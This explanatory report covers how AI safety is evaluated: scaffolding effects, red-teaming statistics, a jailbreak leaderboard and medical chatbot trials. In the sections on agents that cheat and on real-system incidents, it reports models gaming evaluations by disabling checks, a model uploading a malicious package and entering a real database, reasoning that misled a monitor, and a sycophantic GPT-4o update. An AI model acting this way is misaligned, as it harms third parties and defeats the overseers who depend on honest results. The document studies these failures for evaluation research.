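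Models gave a safe answer 75.9 per cent of the time when they answered directly, 75.1 per cent when they could reason in steps with simple tools, and 75.0 per cent when a second copy of the model criticised the first answer. Both changes were within the two percentage points that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as negligible. The remaining scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has the model answer each separately and combines the results. It lowered the figure to 68.6 per cent.

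Much of this fall may come from the test's format. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and the separate calls in map-reduce usually didn't include the answer options. When Gringras put the options back on a sample of 200 questions, four of five models recovered between 40 and 91 per cent of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. A deployment in which users ask open questions might not show the same fall, because those questions have no answer options to leave out.

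The averages also hide large changes in individual models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce cut the share of answers in which Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion from 49.0 to 32.2 per cent, but raised Llama 4's share from 11.0 to 29.8 per cent. Across all models tested on these questions, the change was only 0.4 points. Gemini 3 Pro shifted by only -2.3 to +0.8 points under any scaffold, although Gringras had no valid sycophancy results for it.

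On questions about bias, the critic made models slightly more likely to say when a passage did not contain the answer. But when the passage did contain it, their accuracy fell from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent. An adviser built this way would make fewer prejudiced guesses but would more often fail to report information it had been given.

Together, these results support a weaker claim than the formula might suggest. Testing a model directly can predict the average effect of some scaffolds quite well. But it is poor at predicting how a particular model will do on a particular kind of question, which is what the company deploying that model needs to know.

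### Teams of agents

Scaffolding can also include other copies of the same model. Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single AI agent with a team of nine, made up of one project manager and eight programmers. The team's division of labour resembled that of the longwall method in British mines.

In one experiment, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The researchers made it impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between staying within budget and saving lives. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, because treating n patients brings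 the average cost across all 100 to 500 + 35n dollars.

Teams generally chose worse than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, which meant roughly 16 more deaths among the 28 cases. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1.

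In another experiment, the agents built a program to recommend news articles, a task in which attracting readers conflicted with avoiding misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Someone who had tested Mythos Preview teams only on this task might have judged them almost as safe as a single agent.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program, were less likely to test the whole of it, and did less about the harm they found. Statistically, these behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of that gap but only 16 per cent of the gap on the news task. The researchers assigned the teams at random but could only observe the behaviours, so the gap is well established but the explanation is less certain.

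Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. This usually made teams nearly as safe as the single agent without any change to the model, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety depends on more than the model. But the single agent's better choices came from the model, so the remedy restored a tendency the model had already learned in training.

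The experiments also allow a rough comparison between the effect of the model and the effect of how the agents were organised. On the sepsis task, the choice of model accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in safety scores, and the organisation of the agents accounted for another 16 per cent. On the news task, the model accounted for 24 per cent and the organisation for 6 per cent. All five models came from Anthropic, and testing models from more developers might have increased the model's share.

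### What would settle the point

A larger experiment of the same kind could settle much of the dispute. Researchers would test many models in many scaffolds and contexts, using the same measures of harm throughout, and calculate how much of the variation in harm comes from the model, the scaffold, the context, and particular combinations of them. If the model accounted for nearly all of it, developers could rely mainly on tests of the model. If the combinations mattered most, someone would have to test each system in its setting.

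*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports how reliably 22 benchmarks rank AI agents by ability, though not by safety. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, but 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models. A benchmark that reliably shows which product is better can therefore be a poor guide to which model is better.

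Adding more questions would not fix this. With an unlimited number of questions, the reliability of a ranking of models approaches

V(M) / (V(M) + V(MS)/n)

where V(M) is the variance due to lasting differences between models, V(MS) is the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better, and n is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, a benchmark with two scaffolds can never exceed 0.67, while one with eight could reach 0.89. The nine benchmarks from one of Hardy and colleagues' two sources used only two or three scaffolds each. A safety benchmark that tests every model in one scaffold has the same problem, however many questions it asks.

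The experiments described here varied only one part of C, the task. They had no patients, caseworkers or managers, so they can't show how much users and oversight matter. There is now good evidence that scaffolding matters, but showing that people and institutions matter as much would require trials with human users.

Misuse needs a different test, because attackers hide the context. A company could mix requests from accounts that investigators have linked to phishing with requests from ordinary customers. It could then compare a filter that reads one request at a time with one that reads an account's whole history. If only the account-history filter could pick out the attackers, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about phishing, and the safeguard would belong in the monitoring. If the single-request filter did nearly as well, O'Keefe would have a case for training the model to refuse. The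 answer could easily be different for biological weapons, where fewer honest customers ask the same questions as attackers.

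## What attack testing can and cannot show

A red team that gets the clinic's assistant to send a patient's record to a stranger has proved that the assistant can leak records, but a month of failed attempts would not prove that it is secure, because an attack that nobody tried might still work. CSET (2025), reporting on a workshop it held for researchers, officials and companies, describes a red-team result as a snapshot of what can happen under particular conditions, and says people often treat such a result as a guarantee.

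A failed attack is some evidence that a system is secure. The strength of that evidence depends on how many attacks the testers tried, how they chose them, and whether real attackers would choose the same way.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose testers send a chatbot 1,000 attacks and none succeeds. If the attacks are independent and each has the same chance p of succeeding, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^1000, which is 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent. If p were higher, more than 95 per cent of such tests would produce at least one success, so about 0.3 per cent is the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on p. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n after n attacks with no successes.

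The clean test is compatible with any failure rate from zero to about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures in every million conversations like those tested. To lower the bound to one in a million, the testers would need about three million attempted attacks without a success.

Attackers can improve their odds by trying repeatedly, as they could with the injected emails sent to the clinic. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100), yet the developer could truthfully advertise the system as resisting 99 per cent of attacks. At the upper bound of 0.3 per cent, 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

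These figures are too favourable if the attempts are not independent. A test of 1,000 attempts may consist of 50 attacks, each sent 20 times. If an attack that fails once always fails, the testers have only 50 independent results, and the upper bound is 5.8 per cent. Grading mistakes can also make the figures too favourable. If the grader overlooks a quarter of the successes, the bound for 1,000 independent attempts rises from 0.3 to 0.4 per cent.

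### Attackers who adapt

The bound applies only to attacks chosen in the same way as those in the test. An adaptive attacker reads each reply, changes the wording and keeps whatever brought the model closer to complying. Suppose there are a hundred million possible attacks and 50,000 of them work every time. A random attack then has a 0.05 per cent chance of success, and a test of 1,000 random attacks would miss all the working ones about 61 per cent of the time. But an attacker who finds a working attack can reuse it with a 100 per cent success rate and publish it so that nobody else has to search. A larger random sample would estimate the 0.05 per cent more precisely, but that figure does not predict how often such an attacker will succeed.

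The bound is more useful for accidents, because patients don't study the assistant's replies to find a question that will break it. If the clinic takes 1,000 questions at random from its patients' messages and the assistant answers all of them safely, 0.3 per cent is a fair upper bound on the rate of unsafe answers next month, as long as patients keep asking similar questions.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, apply this reasoning to attack success rates, the percentages that red-team studies usually report. They treat each percentage as an estimate of how often attacks would succeed under a particular threat model. In their usage, the threat model also specifies the range of harmful requests and what counts as success. Two percentages are comparable only if it makes sense to compare the quantities they estimate and if each test measures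 its quantity accurately.

They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. A new drug isn't shown to be better if more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. A red-team comparison is similarly unfair when one attack is scored on a single attempt and another on the best of many. An attack that works 5 per cent of the time has a 72 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 25 independent attempts, so it can look far better than an equally effective attack scored on one attempt. More data would make both figures more precise but wouldn't make the comparison fair.

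A definition of success can also be precise but useless. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". Most jailbreak studies use a more sensible rule, that a model is safe if it refuses harmful requests, but researchers increasingly question that rule.

### The charge of security theatre

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six red-teaming exercises to see whether the term described a single practice. The systems tested ranged from DeepMind's language model Gopher to Microsoft's Bing Chat. One exercise tested for national security risks, but more tested for "harmful" behaviour in general. Crowdsourced testers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two companies described work lasting six or seven months before release.

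Testers given broad instructions did not always test a broad range of harms. In one exercise, testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. The number of successful attacks would therefore reflect how quick the attacks were more than how serious the risks were.

The public reports also varied. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and only one of those three released its full set of 38,961 attacks. None of the reports gave the complete cost. All six exercises found problems, but no company decided against releasing its model. The companies often gave so little detail about repairs that outsiders could not tell whether the problems remained.

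Feffer and colleagues found similar variety in 104 research papers. Of these, 69 dealt with risks that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 with outputs that the reviewers considered unacceptable in any setting, such as leaks of private information. Another 14 covered both and two covered neither. Some papers assumed an attacker who could only type prompts, and others one who could tamper with the training data. A model that resists the first attacker completely might have no defence against the second.

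Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater", a term for measures that reassure people without protecting them. This is a fair criticism of companies that say they have red-teamed a model but give no details. It is less convincing as a criticism of the testing itself. They report that every exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and they acknowledge that companies may do more in private. Their sample of six exercises, found through news stories and company reports, is also small and unrepresentative. Releasing a model after red teaming may be reasonable if the developer has fixed the problems the team found.

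One proposed list of questions is meant to make attack tests easier to judge. Before the test, the organisers should state which version of the system they are testing, which safeguards it has, whom they expect to attack it and how much risk they will accept. They should then say whether the testers' time and computing power match a real attacker's. Afterwards, they should name the person responsible for each repair and explain how they will check that it worked.

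Practice has changed slowly since then. CSET (2024) found that year's public red-teaming event at DEF CON more procedural than the previous one, with a setting closer to a realistic evaluation. But participants at a CSET workshop in December 2024 agreed that there were still no best practices. CSET recommended testing each model with and without its safeguards to show what the safeguards contribute. It also suggested measuring how much a prompt must change to get past a new version, testing whole systems, and having a standards body such as NIST publish agreed methods. *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports* (Ji and Shea-Blymyer, 2026), an interview study presented at DEF CON, still described both testing and reporting as inconsistent.

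More tools are available now, but a tool can test for the wrong threat. CSET's survey of 23 resources for red teaming and related evaluation gives the example of a tool that tries to trick an AI office assistant into emailing confidential information. The tool's results would not show how likely the assistant is to destroy a company's files on its own while working for an honest user.

### Four models under the same attacks

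Attack testing works best for comparing systems, when testers treat them all alike. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and with cyberattacks. The team tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 put together by an experienced red teamer. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports how many of these were "universal jailbreaks", defined as attacks that worked on at least 75 per cent of the requests in one of these areas.

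| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

This is strong evidence for the method. The team used the same attacks, requests and success rule for every model, so the comparison meets Chouldechova and colleagues' first condition, and the gap between 63 and 0 is far too large to be chance. The weaker developers can also act on the results, because every weakness belongs to a known class of attack that other companies already defend against, according to FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Neither a benchmark of a model's knowledge nor a study of honest users would have revealed this gap.

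The table also shows that random testing can badly underestimate an expert attacker. Only 1.8 per cent of the random attacks on Gemini qualified as universal jailbreaks, compared with 46 per cent of the expert's. The expert chose attacks from experience of what usually works, without adapting them to Gemini. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that use a model's replies to improve the next attempt. The two zeros are therefore good evidence of resistance to a wide range of common attacks, but much weaker evidence of resistance to an attacker who adapts.

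A zero also does not mean that the model never gave a harmful answer. An attack that worked on 40 per cent of requests would not count as universal, but it might be enough for someone who needed only one answer. Because every request in the test was harmful, a model that refused everything would have had a perfect score. When the team sent the requests to Claude Fable 5 without any attack, Anthropic's service blocked all of them before the model could reply. The comparison does not show how often the same filters block a chemist's legitimate question.

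The $14,000 figure comes from the rule of three. The team had found no universal jailbreak, so it assumed that the pool held about three, the most that a clean result allows at 95 per cent confidence, and calculated what an attacker would spend on average to find one. An attacker who was lucky or had a better method than random search could spend less. The smaller estimates also depend on how they are calculated. FAR.AI's summary puts the cost of breaking Grok's cyber safeguards at $24, but the estimate rises to $206 when the method accounts for near-duplicate attacks and the cost of confirming that an attack works reliably. The ranking of the models stayed the same across the assumptions that Timm and colleagues tried.

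They used an AI model to grade the answers and checked its grades against human judgments of 600 responses. The grader missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3 per cent of the failures as successes, so the true totals for Grok and Gemini may be higher. The team checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate or would have helped someone carry out an attack. The results therefore show that safeguards failed, but not that a terrorist with $58 could now build a weapon.

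### Agents that cheat

Evaluators also use AI agents as attackers to find out how much a model could help a hacker. An agent's success is evidence of hacking ability only if the agent solved the task as its designers intended. In a 2025 research post for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators implemented it.

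An AI-assisted search of records from CAISI's past evaluations turned up cases of cheating. Some exercises required agents to break into a server through a specific software flaw, but agents crashed the server instead, and the scoring program counted this as a solution. Agents succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8 per cent of runs on the benchmark that included these exercises. If an agent could solve 10 per cent of such tasks without cheating, cheating on that scale would raise its score by almost half.

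The rates were much lower on two other benchmarks, between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent for each kind of cheating, but even rare cheating can distort a comparison. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, CAISI found three cases of GPT-5 taking an answer from the internet, one of o3 doing so, and none for the other models.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked at attempts as well as successes. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model it tested for cheating on cyber tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models and that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1 per cent of runs. This figure is not comparable with CAISI's because it counts attempts, which may fail. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability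 and how often it tried to cheat.

Asking the models about their cheating did not help much, since they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI reviews the records by hand before it publishes a capability result and says that, as far as it knows, no successful cheating has affected those results. It adds that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, another evaluator.

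The consequences of cheating depend on the purpose of the test. If agents cheat on a test of dangerous abilities, a developer will overestimate the danger and may add unnecessary safeguards, but if they cheat on a test of repairing software, the developer will trust them too much. Hamin and Edelman found agents that had passed coding tests by disabling the checks in them. A company that relied on such a score could install a repair that left the flaw in place.

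### Tests that reached real systems

In one AISI evaluation, a mistake in the setup made the task impossible. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems by writing code and running it on an outside internet service. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but similar failures elsewhere affected other organisations.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Each model had to hack into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but the outside company that built the tests had left the connection open.

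In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it because it shared the fictional target's name.

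Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covered three of the incidents. At the time, the company regarded them mainly as operational failures because the models had repeatedly described the internet as simulated. By September it had concluded that this view relied too much on the models' own statements. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points in the record after adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing a task.

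Anthropic writes that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had tested its models extensively, but never in a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. Thousands of clean results on other exercises could not have put an upper bound on how badly the models would behave in this one, for the same reason that testing with random attacks can't limit what an adaptive attacker could do.

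In a later simulated copy of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after stating, this time correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the result to the real world, because a model that recognises a test as harmless might do something in it that it would not do elsewhere.

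The statements also misled an automated monitor. It flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about half when Anthropic showed it only the instructions, actions and results.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about ordinary use. The models had instructions to hack and ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's products. The company found that the filters it sells with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. It also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic was assessing its own models, though it has given METR access for an independent investigation.

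A locked-down test environment would have prevented these break-ins, but it would not necessarily have made the models more careful. In a separate case in July 2026, AISI had deliberately given agents internet access. It counted 19 instances of unauthorised action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two exercises, and reported that the agents' efforts failed and did no known harm (AISI's incident paper, quoted in Willison (2026), *Incident Report*).

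### Counting flaws and measuring harm

Even a correct list of weaknesses does not show how much harm they will do. The best evidence comes from ordinary software, where security companies have tracked both flaws and their use by attackers. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports figures from the security company VulnCheck. By mid-November, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 new flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, and had found most of them with the help of AI. Attackers exploited only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) gives a similar share for flaws discovered by AI.

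At that rate, attackers would use, on average, one flaw in a program with 70 recorded flaws. A program with ten might be more dangerous if one of its flaws let criminals into a hospital's computer systems. The number recorded also depends on how hard people look. When researchers began using AI to search for flaws, the count rose sharply, although much of the code was no worse than before.

Actual attacks have also increased, though apparently by less. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that monthly disclosures of flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in those eight months and 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose by about two-thirds. Google must define exploitation more narrowly than VulnCheck, since 1.4 per cent of 100,000 would be 1,400. Neither count measures how many people each attack affected.

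The low share does not mean the other flaws were harmless. Some may have gone unused because somebody found and fixed them in time, which is what security testing is for. Others may have been used without anyone noticing. The share may also be different for jailbreaks, because a person can copy a published prompt without knowing how to program.

Counts of jailbreaks can also mislead because many may be variations on one idea. Timm and colleagues point out that ten versions of a single attack reveal less about a model's weakness than ten unrelated attacks, so their more careful estimate of cost discounts near-duplicates. A developer might block all ten versions with one fix and report ten fewer jailbreaks, while an unrelated attack still worked.

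To estimate harm, an evaluator would need to know how many people are likely to try an attack, how often it would succeed, and how much each success would harm the victims. A red team can provide evidence about the success rate. Evidence about the other two would have to come from police records, incident reports and studies of attackers. RAND's *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* finds red teaming useful for known risks but limited in identifying unknown or chronic ones. For instance, a red team that counts successful attacks would miss over-reliance on the clinic's assistant.

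## Do tests without users predict what happens to users

Trials with human participants cost far more than benchmarks, and a new model can outdate their results within months. Developers could skip these trials if a benchmark, or a second AI model playing the user, predicted how people would fare. Medical advice is a good test case because doctors can agree on the right answers beforehand and many people already ask chatbots about their health. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that advise patients, cites a poll in which 32 per cent of American adults said they had done so in the past year.

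### The Oxford trial

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed which of five actions, ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance, was best. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

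The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used an internet search or their own knowledge. In one or two scenarios each, participants imagined they were the patient, chose a course of action and listed the conditions they had considered. This continued until every group had produced 600 responses.

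The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models without participants. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| Model | Model alone | Conversation with a participant | Participant's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among people with chatbots. At that ratio, if a third of the people with a chatbot succeeded, about 47 per cent of those without one would too.

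The chatbots made no detectable difference to the course of action people chose. Across all four groups, 43 per cent of responses chose the best action, and most of the mistakes underestimated how urgent the problem was. But the models were also much weaker at this task than at naming conditions. On their own they chose the best action 56.3 per cent of the time on average, and Llama 3 alone was not significantly better than the people using it. The gap between models working alone and people using them is therefore well established for naming conditions and smaller for deciding what to do.

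The trial compared chatbots with a search engine and common sense, which is the choice most people face at home. Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead doctor, said in the University of Oxford's announcement that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician", but the trial can't directly support that statement because it didn't compare chatbots with physicians.

### How the right answer got lost

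The table shows that information was lost at two points. When tested without users, the models received the whole scenario, written by doctors, but in the conversations they received only what the participant typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those.

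The models also contributed to this loss. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In other conversations, a model gave too much weight to one unimportant phrase, such as "Saudi Arabia", or gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail.

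*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the work that most medical benchmarks skip. A patient starts with a vague worry and may not know which facts matter, so a doctor asks questions to find them. In an exam question, somebody has already done this work.

The second loss came after the model had given a useful answer. About two-thirds of the conversations mentioned a relevant condition, but at best little more than half of the participants in those conversations included one in their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7 per cent were correct. Some of the loss therefore came from participants listing fewer conditions, but they also chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the models'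 suggestions at random.

A developer could address the first loss by training the model to ask more questions. Addressing the second would require helping people judge the answer, and none of the 16 benchmarks in Vishwarupe and colleagues' audit scored that kind of help.

### Exams and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues next checked whether tests without users would have predicted these results. They tested the models on 236 questions about the scenarios' medical conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions for a scenario that fewer than 20 per cent of its users got right. Exam scores were largely uncorrelated with participants' results, so a developer could not have used them to find the scenarios in which people would struggle.

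They then replaced the participants with a language model instructed to play the patient, and ran 300 conversations. The simulated patients did better than people both at naming a relevant condition (60.7 per cent of the time) and at choosing the best action (57.3 per cent). They were also much more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the best action or none did.

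The simulation was also weak at showing which scenarios were hardest, which would have made it useful even though it was too optimistic. For GPT-4o, when simulated patients did 10 points better at choosing an action in one scenario than in another, real people did about 3 points better. For naming conditions there was no relationship, though with ten scenarios per model the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. The trial also included only three models, too few to show whether a developer can use exams or simulations to predict which of two models will serve people better.

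Simulated users have the same faults outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer service tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start, objected less when something went wrong and often rated the agent more generously. A developer who tested only with them would see little of the first loss in the Oxford trial. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026), which used language models to imitate participants in behavioural trials, also notes that the models' answers vary less than people's. This matters for safety because the people most likely to be harmed may be those who behave unusually.

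### What the trial leaves open

The participants were not ill, so it is hard to say whether real patients would do better or worse. Someone with a real headache can notice it getting worse and has a stronger reason to read the chatbot's answer carefully. They may also be too frightened or in too much pain to do so. The scenarios described common conditions, and all the participants lived in a country where anyone can see a doctor for free.

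The models in the trial date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether people using them will do any better. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with models from 2026, and each of the newer studies addresses only part of the question.

*CARE-Bench* cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service. The service recommended too little care in 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8 per cent of cases that people could have treated at home. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the study made the chatbot choose among four lettered options and stopped it from asking questions, which is not how people use it. Tests without users may therefore also make a product look worse than it is. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested newer models,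 including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, with messages written in a patient's style, but no patients took part.

*SymptomAI* (2026) describes an agent built on Google's Gemini that people with real symptoms used. The agent interviews them, and some versions work through the questions a doctor would ask, which might reduce the first loss. But doctors judged the accuracy of the agent's diagnoses, so the comparison doesn't show whether people understood the diagnoses or sought the right care.

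The user's training may matter as much as the model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 medical students to diagnose cases with or without a language model. Students with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without. Medical students know which symptoms to mention and can recognise a plausible suggestion, so both losses in the Oxford trial should be smaller for them. The Oxford result is good evidence about untrained people using an ordinary chatbot, but much weaker evidence about professionals.

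### A tool for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In 2025 the company tested AI Consult, a program that uses GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during a visit. It shows a green tick if it finds nothing wrong, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician makes every decision.

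Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic had access to an AI decision-support tool. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. This meant one fewer diagnostic error for about every 18 visits.

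This result depended on more than the quality of the model. During the first month, Penda trained the clinicians but did little else to encourage them, and treatment errors fell by only 4.3 per cent, which could have been chance. Clinicians were leaving red warnings unresolved in 35 to 40 per cent of visits. Penda's staff watched them work and found that the program had become too slow to give its advice in time, which tests before release had not revealed. They cut the average response time to under three seconds. An earlier version had sent its warnings as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, when the clinician had often already explained the plan and felt awkward about changing it.

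Penda also appointed respected clinicians in each clinic to coach their colleagues, and showed every user how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with others'. The share of visits ending with a red warning fell to 20 per cent, but stayed at about 40 per cent in the comparison group. Penda knew the second figure because the program ran silently for clinicians without access and recorded the warnings it would have given.

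Penda used GPT-4o throughout, so no benchmark score for the model could have predicted the improvement after the first month. Penda sped up the software and coached its staff over the same few weeks, so it is less clear which change helped most. Errors in ordering tests were an exception, falling slightly less in the main period than in the first month.

OpenAI funded the study, selected the doctors who rated the notes and supplied several of the authors. Those doctors often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. They saw only the notes, and because the tool prompts clinicians to complete their notes, some of the measured improvement could have been better record-keeping. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. This difference was not statistically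 significant, and Penda got no answer from about 60 per cent of patients.

### From better decisions to healthier patients

A second trial, which began four days after the first study ended, followed patients more closely in the same network and with the same tool. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the Penda study, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

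Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but this could have been chance. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The tool may therefore have a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

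The notes did improve. Experts were more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool, which agrees with the first study. Agweyu and colleagues give several reasons why patients might not have recovered more often. Many patients get better or worse for reasons a clinic can't affect, Penda's standards were already fairly high, and two weeks may be too short for some benefits to appear. Penda also offered no extra incentives to use the tool during this trial. When experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings, they judged 92 per cent mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed only 19.5 per cent in full and another 57.3 per cent in part, so good advice was lost here too, even though the users had medical training.

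Bad advice doesn't always harm the patient either. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study in 16 Kenyan clinics in which an AI system made harmful recommendations in 7.8 per cent of visits. Clinicians adopted these fully or partly in 59 per cent of cases, which is nearly one visit in twenty. The researchers followed up the patients and found no resulting harm. Counting only harmful recommendations would have overestimated the damage, although a study of this size could easily miss a rare death.

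The Nairobi trials show that adding users to a test is not enough if the test measures only their decisions. The first study supports the claim that clinicians made better decisions, at least on paper, but not the claim that patients became healthier.

### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By that Sunday the company had concluded something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

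OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains which tests the update had passed. Benchmarks of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, as did the A/B test, in which the company gives some users a new version and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. No test at that stage measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, though the company also checked answers about subjects such as suicide.

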